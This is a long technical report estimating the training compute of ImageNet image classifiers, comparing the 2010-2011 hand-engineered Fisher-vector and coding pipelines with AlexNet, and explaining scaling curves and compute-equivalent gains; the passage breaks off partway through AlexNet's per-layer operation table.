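# The compute cost of image recognition accuracy before and after the 2012 shift to deep learning

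## What it means to say that an accuracy level costs a certain amount of compute

Image recognition is the task of naming what a photograph shows. Until 2011, engineers chose the features that the best programs measured, such as gradients, textures and colours, and only the later stages learned from examples. In 2012 a neural network now called AlexNet beat those programs by a wide margin in a yearly contest, and networks of its type soon replaced them. A neural network also learns its features from examples, by adjusting millions of internal numbers to improve its answers. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, which people in the field call compute.

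The 2012 shift to deep learning may have lowered or raised the compute needed for accurate image recognition, or it may have replaced one relation between compute and accuracy with another. Which of these happened interests people who forecast AI from the growth of computing power, because the field changed its method but kept the same test. The question is easy to answer badly because saying that an accuracy level "costs" a certain amount of compute can mean several things.

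### The contest and its scores

The test comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. From 2010, its organisers ran the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) on a subset of these images. The last round was in 2017, according to ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017). As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), entrants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, plus 50,000 for checking their progress. They then labelled a further 100,000 test images (150,000 in the first year) whose correct answers the organisers kept back.

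The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced 90 more with dog breeds in 2012, after which the list stayed fixed. Scores from 2010 and 2012 therefore come from similar but not identical tests.

Each photograph has one official label, even when it shows several things. A picture of a strawberry beside an apple may be labelled only "strawberry", although a program that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose official label is among the five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose official label matches the first guess. Random guessing would score 0.5% for top-5 and 0.1% for top-1.

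Russakovsky and colleagues found that top-1 and top-5 accuracy ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5. The two figures are not interchangeable, and later research uses both, so "80% on ImageNet" is ambiguous unless the measure is named. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses 79.1% top-5 accuracy as its reference level, while *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses top-1 accuracy.

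### Counting the compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. It measures a quantity, unlike FLOP/s (operations per second), which measures how fast a chip works.

A recognition system uses compute once in training, when it is fitted to the example images, and again each time someone runs it to label a new photograph. The two amounts can change separately. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the compute needed to run a network at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, which is separate from the fall in training compute. Historical comparisons usually use training compute. Hernandez and Brown chose it because they cared more about which systems people could build at all than about how much compute it took to use them.

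Papers seldom state their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* set out two ways of doing so, and the research organisation Epoch AI later explained both in detail. One is to count operations:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × epochs × images

In a forward pass, the network processes one image and produces a guess. During training, a backward pass follows, which calculates how to adjust each of the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. This takes two calculations for every layer, one for the layer's own numbers and one for the signals coming into it, and each takes about as much compute as the forward pass. Training on an image therefore takes about 3 times as much compute as a forward pass alone, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. An epoch is one full run through the training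 images.

The alternative starts from the hardware:

training compute = seconds × processors × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 1, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

OpenAI estimated the training compute of VGG, a 2014 convolutional network (a network that applies the same learned filters across the whole image), both by counting operations and from hardware time. VGG needs about 16 billion multiply-adds per image. A multiply-add is two operations, so a forward pass takes 32 billion FLOP. Some software counts it as one, which halves the estimate. Multiplying by 3 to cover the forward and backward passes, by 74 epochs and by 1.2 million images gives 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For the hardware estimate, four graphics processors (GPUs), each with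 a peak of 5.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s, ran for 15 days. At an assumed utilisation of 33%, this gives 8.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10¹⁹.

Epoch AI compared the two methods on several models and found that their estimates agreed within a factor of 1.7. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3 for systems after 2012, but only within a factor of ten for earlier ones, whose papers often leave out the hardware details. The main weakness of the hardware method is that utilisation has to be guessed. OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its current database, gives 30 to 50% for large training runs and recommends counting operations where the details allow it. A twofold difference between two published estimates therefore means little, and a comparison with systems from before 2012 is reliable only if the estimates differ by a factor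 of at least ten.

The factor of 3 also applies only to neural networks. A hand-engineered pipeline has no backward pass through its features, so its training compute is the compute needed to extract features from every training image and then fit the classifier. Neither formula includes pretraining (earlier training on another, usually larger, collection) or the trial runs that researchers discard while settling on a design. Epoch AI recommends counting pretraining but not the trial runs. The formulas also leave out human effort, so FLOP counts understate the work behind a method that owes its accuracy to years of feature design.

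### Why hours and dollars give other rankings

Machine-hours are easier to find in papers than FLOP, but they can't be compared directly across years because chips get faster. In Epoch AI's survey of published work, the average GPU had a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2012 and 6.47 × 10¹³ in 2021, at the same numerical precision. At equal utilisation, one GPU-day in 2021 therefore provided as much computation as about 41 in 2012. A system that took 20 GPU-days in 2012 used about half the FLOP of one that took a single GPU-day in 2021.

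Dollar costs reflect still more factors, since they also fall when chips get cheaper, cloud prices drop or utilisation improves, even if the recognition method stays the same. Hernandez and Brown cite DawnBench, a contest for cheap and fast training, where the price of reaching 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. They measured a tenfold reduction in the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy.

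FLOP is the best of the three measures for comparing methods, but it doesn't capture advances that save time and energy without reducing the number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Flash Attention, a faster way of carrying out a standard step in modern networks. Anyone waiting or paying for a result would consider that progress.

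### Scaling curves, plateaus and gains

A method usually becomes more accurate with more compute, so it has no single accuracy or amount of compute. The scaling curve of a family of methods is the best accuracy it reaches at each level of training compute. The definition uses the best accuracy because a badly tuned run makes the method look worse than it is. A published system gives one point on or below the curve.

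Researchers often describe such curves with a power law:

error = E + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, A sets the general level of the curve, and α sets how steeply error falls as compute grows. E is the error that more compute cannot remove. If E is above zero, the family's accuracy approaches a plateau but never passes it.

A method's accuracy can plateau because the training data is limited. Erdil and Besiroglu model ImageNet accuracy as the product of two S-shaped terms, one rising with compute and the other with the number of training images. If the number of images is fixed, adding compute pushes the compute term toward 1, and accuracy levels off at the value of the data term.

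The compute-equivalent gain expresses a difference in accuracy between two methods as a difference in compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for add-ons to language models, but the calculation is general. Both methods are trained as well as possible with the same compute C. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that the old method would need to match the new one's performance. If the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

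Gundlach and colleagues turned this single number into a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The ratio is the same, but they index it by the old method's compute, whereas Davidson and colleagues started from the new method's. The choice matters only if the gain varies with compute, in which case a quoted gain can't be interpreted without knowing the amount of compute it refers to and which method used it.

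How f behaves depends on how the two curves differ. We ignore plateaus for now and assume the old method's error is A / C^α.

Suppose that, at every compute budget C, the new method reaches the accuracy the old one reached with kC. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the new method's curve is the old one shifted left by a constant distance. The ratio of old to new compute at equal accuracy, f(C), is then k at every budget, so one measurement is enough to find it.

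Now suppose the slope changes, so that the new method's error is B / C^β with β larger than α. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

and f grows with C. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, a hundredfold larger budget makes the gain ten times larger. At small budgets f can even fall below 1, which means that the new method is the worse choice there. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to ordinary algorithms: one whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem can lose to one whose time grows with the square, if it has a large fixed overhead and the problem is small. Gains of both sorts turn up in practice, as Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments on language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates how far apart they can drift: two methods might each give a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and at 10²⁵ FLOP one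 still gives 2 while the other gives 1,000.

When the old method plateaus, C′ does not exist for any accuracy above the plateau, because no amount of compute gets the old method there. People sometimes call the gain infinite, but Gundlach and colleagues call it undefined, which is more careful.

### Three answers that can all be true

An invented example shows how these ideas differ. Both methods reach 60% accuracy with 1 arbitrary unit of compute. Every tenfold increase in compute then halves the remaining distance to the old method's plateau of 80%, or to 100% for the new method.

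| Accuracy | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 75% | 100 | 4.8 | 21 |
| 77.5% | 1,000 | 6.8 | about 150 |
| 80% | out of reach | 10 | no finite value |
| 90% | out of reach | 100 | no finite value |
| 95% | out of reach | 1,000 | no finite value |

Suppose users of the old method had stopped at 100 units of compute and 75% accuracy because a tenfold increase in compute would have added only 2.5 percentage points. After the change of method, a laboratory uses 1,000 units and reaches 95%.

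The compute needed to reach 75% accuracy fell by a factor of 21, while the compute used by the best system rose by a factor of ten. Neither factor describes the whole change, because the two methods lie on curves of different shape, and the gain ranges from 1 in some rows of the table to no finite value in others. These three observations would also apply to any real change of method that followed this pattern.

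These changes can happen separately. If the new curve had been the old one shifted tenfold to the left, reaching 75% would have taken 10 units of compute instead of 100, but accuracy would still have plateaued at 80%, and there would have been little reason to use 1,000 units. The compute used by record-setting systems can also increase without any change in method, if budgets grow.

The three answers need different evidence. Showing that an accuracy level came to need less compute requires two compute figures for that level. Compute figures for the record holders are enough to show that the best systems came to use more. A difference in shape is harder to establish, because it requires several points on both curves, and the old method's curve has to extend to amounts of compute that nobody used on it. Hernandez and Brown suggest extrapolating the scaling curves of older models for this purpose.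 This extrapolation can be calculated for almost any method, but near a plateau a small error in the fitted curve can make an accuracy level that needs a finite amount of compute appear unreachable.

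## Hand-engineered pipelines up to 2011: how they worked and what they cost

A scaling curve for the older methods has to start from systems that people built and timed, and two teams published enough detail about their systems to estimate the compute they used. NEC-UIUC, from NEC Laboratories America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers University, won the 2010 contest with 71.8% top-5 accuracy. Lin, Lv and colleagues described its system in 2011 in *Large-scale Image Classification*. Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) came second. Two of its members, Sánchez and Perronnin, reached 74.3% on the same test images in 2011 with the system described in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*.

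Both systems were hand-engineered pipelines in which only the encoding and the final classifier were learned from data. They computed a description of each of thousands of small patches in a photograph, encoded each description by comparing it with a catalogue of typical ones, pooled the codes into one long vector, and scored that vector once for each of the 1,000 categories.

### Describing the patches

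The XRCE system first shrank each photograph to 100,000 pixels, roughly 316 by 316, and then took overlapping square patches from all over it. Researchers call this dense sampling because the patches cover the whole image instead of a few selected points. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) gives typical settings of patches 24 pixels wide, one every 4 pixels, at five scales, which makes about 10,000 patches per image.

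For each patch, the program computed a descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises the patch's appearance. The most common was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). At every pixel in the patch, SIFT measures how steeply brightness changes and in which direction. It divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid and, in each cell, adds up the strength of the changes in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It then scales the list to unit length, so that a photograph with twice the contrast gives the same result. Finally, it caps each number at 0.2 and rescales the list, so that one strong edge doesn't dominate the descriptor.

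The descriptor for a patch on the rim of a petal therefore has large values for one direction in the cells along the rim. The designers hand-engineered the descriptor to tolerate small shifts. If the rim moves by a pixel or two, it usually stays in the same cells and the descriptor barely changes.

NEC-UIUC used two other descriptors, HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) and LBP (local binary patterns). Dalal and Triggs had developed HOG to find people in photographs. It also counts brightness changes by direction, but it evens out contrast across overlapping blocks of cells. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), they varied each stage of the computation separately and found that fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells and good contrast normalisation all mattered. LBP compares each pixel with its neighbours, writes 1 for brighter and 0 for darker, and counts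 the resulting patterns. Lin and colleagues combined the two because HOG captures shape and LBP captures texture.

The XRCE team paired SIFT with a descriptor of local colour, which has 96 numbers. They reduced both to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, a statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This cheap step mattered a good deal. On PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 20 categories and about 10,000 images, Sánchez and colleagues scored 54.5% without the reduction and over 60% with it. (Scores on that benchmark are mean average precision, which is not comparable with top-5 accuracy.)

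### Coding against a codebook

The sunflower image is now a set of about 10,000 descriptors, and a simple classifier can't compare one such set with another. Its input must be a single fixed-length vector in which each position means the same thing for every image.

The standard solution was the bag of visual words. Engineers grouped descriptors from many images into clusters and kept the cluster centres as a codebook of "visual words". The program replaced each descriptor in a new image with the nearest word and counted how often each word occurred. This discarded the distance between each descriptor and its word, and both teams found ways to keep some of that information.

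NEC-UIUC used two coding methods. Local coordinate coding finds the 20 codebook words nearest to a descriptor and computes the weighted sum of those words that best reconstructs it, with weights that add up to 1. The code holds these weights in the positions for those 20 words and zeros everywhere else. Super-vector coding uses only the nearest word but also records the difference between the descriptor and that word. With a codebook of p words and descriptors of d numbers, its code has (d + 1)p positions.

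The choice of algorithm within a hand-engineered pipeline had a large effect on computing time. *ImageNet classification*, the slides by Lin, Lv and colleagues for the 2010 workshop, compared local coordinate coding with ordinary sparse coding, which solves a harder optimisation problem for the same purpose. For an image with 7,000 patches and a codebook of 8,192 words, sparse coding took about ten minutes and local coordinate coding about two seconds. Local coordinate coding was thus about 300 times faster, and Lin and colleagues found that its accuracy was often as good or better.

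### The Fisher vector

The XRCE team replaced the codebook with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats descriptors as coming from N overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Cluster i has a weight wᵢ (its share of all descriptors), a centre μᵢ and a spread σᵢ. The team fitted the model once, on a large sample of descriptors, and then used it for every image.

A new image has T descriptors x₁ to x_T. Each belongs partly to every cluster, in proportions that sum to 1:

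γₜ(i) = wᵢ uᵢ(xₜ) / Σⱼ wⱼ uⱼ(xₜ)

Here uᵢ(xₜ) is the probability density of cluster i at the point xₜ. For each cluster, the Fisher vector then records two quantities:

G(μ, i) = 1/(T√wᵢ) × Σₜ γₜ(i) (xₜ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

G(σ, i) = 1/(T√(2wᵢ)) × Σₜ γₜ(i) [(xₜ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² − 1]

The program does these calculations separately for each of the D numbers in a descriptor. G(μ, i) measures whether the image's descriptors lie to one side of the cluster's centre, and G(σ, i) measures whether they are more spread out than in the model. Together they give the direction in which to change the model's centres and spreads to fit the image better, rescaled so that the vector's entries are comparable. If an image's patches matched the model exactly, every entry would be zero. The vector therefore mainly records how the image differs from typical photographs.

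For example, suppose a descriptor has a single number and the model has one cluster, with centre 10 and spread 2. An image has three patches, with values 12, 12 and 14. They lie 1, 1 and 2 spreads above the centre, so G(μ) is the average of these distances, 1.33. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each gives 0, 0 and 3, whose average is 1, and dividing by √2 gives G(σ) = 0.71. If the number measures brightness, the patches are brighter and more scattered than usual.

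A real system has many clusters and also repeats the calculation for R regions of the image. With two quantities for each of D descriptor numbers, N clusters and R regions, the length of the vector is

E = 2DNR

Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink's *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification* used 64-dimensional descriptors (D), 256 clusters (N) and eight regions (R) for the 2010 contest, which gives 262,144 numbers per image. The 2011 system used 1,024 clusters and four regions, which gives 524,288.

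The program then takes the square root of every entry, keeping its sign, and scales the vector to unit length. These two small corrections take almost no computation, but together they raised the score on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 49.6% to 59.6%. Also using regions raised it to 61.8%.

The Fisher vector also scored higher than the bag of words with less computation. Nearly all the computation for either code goes into measuring how close each descriptor is to each cluster, so it grows with the number of clusters. On the same benchmark, Sánchez and colleagues got 56.7% from a bag of words with about 32,000 clusters and 61.8% from a Fisher vector with 256, which was about 128 times faster to compute.

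### Pooling and a thousand classifiers

The Fisher vector averages over all patches, which loses their positions. A photo of a sunflower with sky above and grass below would produce much the same vector upside down. Spatial pooling restores a rough layout by computing one vector for the whole image and others for parts of it, then joining them end to end. The 2011 XRCE system used four regions: the whole image and its top, middle and bottom thirds. NEC-UIUC used four to ten regions, depending on the feature set.

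The classifiers are the first part of the pipeline that depends on the categories. Each category has an offset b and a list of weights w, one for each number in the image vector x. To compute the score for "sunflower", w·x + b, the program multiplies each number in x by its sunflower weight, adds up the products, and adds b. It does this for all 1,000 categories and guesses the five with the highest scores.

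Both teams used stochastic gradient descent to train linear support vector machines (SVMs), one for each class against all the others. The sunflower classifier, for example, was trained on about 1,200 pictures of sunflowers, labelled +1, and more than a million other pictures, labelled −1. The program processes the pictures one at a time. If a picture's score has the right sign and is far enough from zero, the weights barely change. Otherwise, the program shifts the weights slightly toward the picture's vector if it shows a sunflower, or away from that vector if it doesn't.

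Hand-engineered systems could still learn a great deal from data. The 1,000 classifiers in the 2011 XRCE system had over a billion weights in total, counting those for both SIFT and colour features. But each classifier could only add up evidence from the features, and errors in the final answer never changed how the program described a patch.

### How long the two systems took to train

The NEC-UIUC team extracted six sets of features, which differed in descriptor, coding method and regions. Extracting one set took a single processor thread between 2 and 15 seconds per image, depending on the coding method. At that rate, one thread would have needed 27 to 208 days to process 1.2 million images. The team divided the work among 20 machines with six workers each, which reduced the time per set to between six hours and two days.

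Training classifiers on all six feature sets took up to a week on 12 eight-core machines. A weighted sum of the six sets' scores gave 71.8% top-5 and 52.9% top-1 accuracy. The team's best single method had reached about 65% top-5, so the other feature sets added roughly seven percentage points.

Sánchez and Perronnin used one machine with two quad-core Xeon processors. Each core ran two threads, so they counted 16 CPUs. Each channel (SIFT or colour) took about 3.5 days, with two spent computing descriptors and Fisher vectors and one and a half spent training classifiers. SIFT alone gave 67.9% top-5 accuracy. Averaging its scores with those of the colour channel gave 74.3% top-5 and 54.3% top-1 accuracy.

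Training classifiers took a much larger share of the compute on ImageNet than on small benchmarks. Sánchez and colleagues attributed 65% of the time in the two-hour run on PASCAL VOC 2007 to descriptors, 25% to Fisher vectors and only 2% to training classifiers. The time needed to describe images grows with the number of images, but the time for one-against-all training grows with the number of images times the number of categories. ImageNet had about 120 times as many training images as the 2010 PASCAL benchmark and 50 times as many categories, so Lin and colleagues calculated that an hour of classifier training on PASCAL would become 6,000 hours, or 250 days.

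Each team reduced the training computation differently. NEC-UIUC kept a running average of the weights during training, which gave good classifiers after 5 passes through the data, while the ordinary method needed tens of passes. On each pass, Sánchez and Perronnin trained each classifier on all the images of its own category but only an equal number of randomly chosen others. Fifty passes covered about 5% of the other images, and ten times as many passes improved accuracy by only one or two points.

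### Waiting for the disk

These calculations leave out the time spent reading data from disk, which was often the real limit. A Fisher vector of 524,288 numbers at four bytes each takes up 2 megabytes, so the vectors for all the contest's images fill about 2.8 terabytes for each channel. No ordinary machine had that much memory in 2011, so the program had to read the vectors from disk again on every pass. For each number it read, a linear classifier did only one multiplication and one addition to compute the score, and perhaps as much again to correct the weights.

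Lin and colleagues calculated that reading their largest feature set once, 1.37 terabytes at 20 megabytes per second, would take 19 hours. They had also tried LIBLINEAR, a standard program for training linear classifiers, on a simplified 80-gigabyte set, but it produced nothing useful in two weeks. To reduce the reading, they ran several programs on each machine that trained different categories at the same time on the same block of data, so each machine read the data only once per pass. A pass over one of the large sets still took about 20 hours on three machines.

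With uncompressed vectors of 262,144 numbers, the XRCE machine kept only one of its 16 processing units busy on average. Sánchez and Perronnin solved this by compressing the vectors with product quantisation. They cut each vector into groups of eight numbers and found 256 typical patterns for each group position. The program then stored only the index of the closest pattern, which reduced each group from 32 bytes to one. Many clusters also had no patches assigned to them, so a single bit could represent each resulting block of zeros. That roughly doubled the saving, to a factor of 64.

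The compressed training set took up 20 gigabytes, so it fit in the machine's 48 gigabytes of memory. During training, the program unpacked one vector at a time by looking up the patterns, used it and discarded it. All 16 units could now work at once, and training 1,000 classifiers took about five and a half hours. On PASCAL VOC 2007, where the uncompressed version was also feasible, this level of compression lowered the score from 58.3% to 57.3%.

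Compression slightly increased the number of operations and slightly reduced accuracy for a given vector, so it looks like a small step backwards when measured in FLOP. But it made the more accurate system possible, because the team could not train on the long vectors "in a reasonable amount of time" without it. Since compression shortened training while adding operations, machine-hours from this period are a poor guide to how much arithmetic the machines performed.

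### Estimating the FLOP

Neither team published an operation count, so the FLOP figures here are this report's estimates. One method uses hardware time, and the other counts the classifiers' operations directly.

The hardware method needs the processors' peak speed. Xeon cores of that generation could perform at most eight single-precision operations per clock cycle, four additions and four multiplications. Lin and colleagues give 2 GHz for their feature extraction machines, and the estimate assumes the same for the machines that trained the classifiers, which makes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per core. For XRCE, the contest slides give 2.53 GHz, and the estimate assumes that the 2011 machine was equally fast. Its 16 "CPUs" count as eight physical cores, because two threads on one core share the same arithmetic units, so their combined peak was 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The estimate uses 17% utilisation,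 which OpenAI assumed for CPUs, with 5% and 33% as outer limits.

NEC-UIUC extracted six sets of features from each image. The fastest set took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 15, so all six together took between 25 and 77 seconds. For 1.2 million images, this comes to between 3.0 × 10⁷ and 9.2 × 10⁷ core-seconds, or 0.8 to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 17% utilisation. XRCE extracted the features for its two channels in four days on one machine, which comes to about 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

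The XRCE figure can be roughly checked by counting operations. Comparing one descriptor with one cluster takes about four operations for each of 64 numbers. With 10,000 patches per image, 1,024 clusters and 1.26 million images, that comes to 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per channel, or 6.6 × 10¹⁵ for both, excluding the computation of the descriptors themselves. So 17% seems about right for this stage, unless the team's program skipped many of the comparisons.

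Hardware time gives an estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the NEC-UIUC classifiers. This assumes that 12 machines ran for a full week with six programs each, the number the team ran on the machines it describes. The estimate for the XRCE classifiers is 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, based on three days on the XRCE machine.

A direct count starts from the number of training steps. In one step, one classifier looks at one image. NEC-UIUC had 1,000 classifiers, 1.2 million images and 5 passes, or 6 × 10⁹ steps for each feature set. A full step takes three vector operations, one to compute the score and two to update the weights, and each needs two FLOP per number in the vector. The six vectors have 1,179,648 numbers in total. If every step had updated the weights and no vector had contained zeros, the total would be

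6 × 10⁹ × 6 × 1,179,648 = 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

But the classifier updates its weights only when its score is not good enough, and local coordinate coding produces mostly zeros. Counting only the scores for the three super-vector sets gives a lower limit of 0.9 × 10¹⁶.

XRCE trained each classifier in 200 passes over about 2,520 images, half of them from the classifier's own category. For 1,000 classifiers, this took 5 × 10⁸ steps per channel, a twelfth as many as NEC-UIUC used for one feature set. Each step processed 524,288 numbers at two to four FLOP per number, so the total for both channels was 1.1 to 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

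| | NEC-UIUC (2010) | Sánchez and Perronnin (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 71.8% | 74.3% |
| Features, by hardware time at 17% utilisation | 0.8–2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Classifiers, by hardware time at 17% utilisation | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Classifiers, by counting operations | 0.9–4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1–2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total, with the count for classifiers | 0.9–2.9 × 10¹⁷ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
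| Total if utilisation for features was 5% to 33% | 0.3–5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4–2 × 10¹⁶ |

*FLOP figures are this report's own estimates.*

For the classifiers, estimating from hardware time gives about 3 to 13 times as many FLOP as counting operations does for NEC-UIUC, and about 3 to 6 times as many for XRCE. The counts imply that the processors ran at between 1% and 6% of their peak during this stage. That is plausible for work that performs so few operations on each number it fetches, so the totals use the counts. Another of XRCE's timings also fits. Training on vectors half as long took five and a half hours, presumably with the team's usual 50 passes. Training on the full-length vectors with four times as many passes should take eight times as long, or 44 hours. Sánchez and Perronnin report a day and a half.

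The totals could be several times too high or too low. Feature extraction also includes comparing, sorting and copying, which are not floating-point arithmetic. The NEC-UIUC system took roughly 1/90 to 1/30 of the 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP that OpenAI counted for the 2014 VGG network.

### How loosely cost and accuracy were related

By these estimates, XRCE, the more accurate of the two systems, needed between 8 and 28 times less computation than NEC-UIUC. The guess about utilisation doesn't affect which system needed less, since XRCE used about 1,300 core-hours and NEC-UIUC used roughly 20,000 to 38,000.

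*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, by the organisers Berg, Li and Deng (2010), charted the entries' top-5 error against training time, on an axis that ends at 3,500 CPU-hours. The published run times of the winner, NEC-UIUC, would put it far beyond that limit, so the chart must either have left it out or have counted its time differently. The only labelled entry, from the University of California, Irvine, finished fourth among the 11 teams with 53.4%, even though it had trained on only the first 400 images of each category, about a third of the data.

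Some entrants avoided most of the computation needed to extract features. ImageNet (2010) supplied ready-made SIFT features so that more teams could take part. Among the entries that used them, SRI International's reached 25% top-5 accuracy and one from a Nanyang Technological University team reached 42%, according to ImageNet's table of results. Accuracy evidently depended a great deal on how a team used the features.

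XRCE's own progress is a cleaner comparison because the method stayed the same. Its contest entry scored 66.4%. Sánchez and colleagues listed 1,140 CPU-hours for that entry's SIFT channel, including 960 for 500 classifier training passes. They noted that 50 passes would have done about as well, which would have cut the total to 276 CPU-hours. The 2011 system scored 74.3% and took 16 CPUs 3.5 days per channel, or 1,344 CPU-hours. Accuracy rose by about eight points, while CPU time per channel rose by less than a fifth. The team had moved its computation from repeated passes, which were adding almost nothing, to more patches and clusters.

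Compute still mattered. The extra patches and clusters required significant computation, and longer vectors helped more as the number of categories grew. But published systems were often well below the best accuracy their compute allowed, so a line drawn through their results would not show how the method's accuracy scaled with compute.

In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (2010), Deng, Berg and colleagues tested four common methods on 10,184 ImageNet categories, with 4.5 million images for training and as many for testing. Training one linear classifier on bag-of-words vectors took an hour on a 2.66 GHz processor, so training one for every category took more than a CPU-year. A stronger classifier, which also used spatial regions, would have taken over 100 CPU-years in its original form and took 6 with a fast approximation. Running all the experiments once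 took weeks on 66 machines.

The six CPU-years bought the best result, a top-1 accuracy of 6.4%. But the linear classifiers, after their CPU-year of training, did worse than a method with no classifier training at all, which simply gave each test image the label of the most similar training images. The margin was about half a percentage point, or 11 to 16% in relative terms. With 200 categories the order had been the reverse, and the linear classifiers had led by around ten points. (Looking up neighbours is not free either: comparing every test image with every training image took a CPU-year of its own.)

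Deng and colleagues suspected that the one-against-all scheme was at fault, because each added category requires another classifier that can produce false positives. The XRCE results suggest that the features were at least partly responsible. On the same 10,184 categories, Sánchez and Perronnin kept the one-against-all linear classifiers but replaced the bag of words with Fisher vectors of about 131,000 numbers, and reached 16.7% accuracy.

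## AlexNet in 2012: what it cost and what it bought

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto without hand-engineered features. The network's input is the red, green and blue values of the pixels, and training adjusts every stage between the pixels and the answer. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper, gives enough detail to count the network's operations layer by layer.

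### Eight layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its input is a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each filter in the first layer is a grid of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 learned weights. The program lays the filter over one corner of the crop, multiplies each colour value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this. The layer applies each of its 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions, so it turns the image into 290,400 numbers.

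The second layer applies its own filters to these numbers, so it can respond to combinations of the patterns the first layer picks out. The later layers build on it in the same way. After the first, second and fifth layers, the program shrinks the output by keeping only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. In the fully connected layers, every output has a separate weight for every input. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category, which the program converts into probabilities.

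After training, many of the first-layer filters responded to stripes of a particular width and angle, and others to blobs of colour. The stripe filters respond to directional brightness changes like those the designers of SIFT had chosen to measure, but the network learned these filters from the training images.

A convolutional layer reuses its filters across the image, so it has few weights but does a lot of arithmetic with them. AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold about 2.3 million of its 61 million weights but perform 92% of its multiplications.

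AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so the team put half of the filters on each of two cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input only from their own card, which halved the arithmetic in those layers. Ignoring this split makes an estimate of the whole network's arithmetic 57% too high.

### The training run

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, as the pipeline teams had trained their classifiers, but they used it to adjust the weights in all eight layers. The program adjusted the weights after every 128 images and went through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times. The team made the adjustments ten times smaller whenever accuracy on the validation images stopped improving, which happened three times. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which were made for video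 games.

Two design choices had a large effect on the compute needed to train AlexNet. One was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. Older networks used smooth curves that flatten out for large inputs, where the corrections made during training become tiny. In a test on a small four-layer network and a simpler set of images, ReLUs reached the same training error in a sixth of the passes. If that ratio had held for AlexNet, training with the older curves would have taken about a month.

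The other choice, dropout, increased the compute needed for training. With 61 million weights, the network could partly memorise its training images instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. For each image, dropout randomly sets each output of the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half, so no part of the network can depend on another part being present. This roughly doubled the number of passes needed for training, so about half of AlexNet's training compute was used to prevent memorisation.

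The team also varied the training images by cropping them at random positions, mirroring them and shifting their colours. This added almost no training time, because the CPU prepared the next batch while the graphics cards worked on the current one.

### Counting the operations

Each output of a layer takes one multiply-add per weight that feeds it. The layer sizes in the paper therefore determine the number of multiply-adds in a forward pass.

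| Layer | Outputs | Weights per output | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 290,400 | 363 | 105 |
| Convolutional 2 | 186,624 | 1,200 | 224 |
| Convolutional 3 | 64,896 | 2,304 | 150 |
| Convolutional 4 | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112 |
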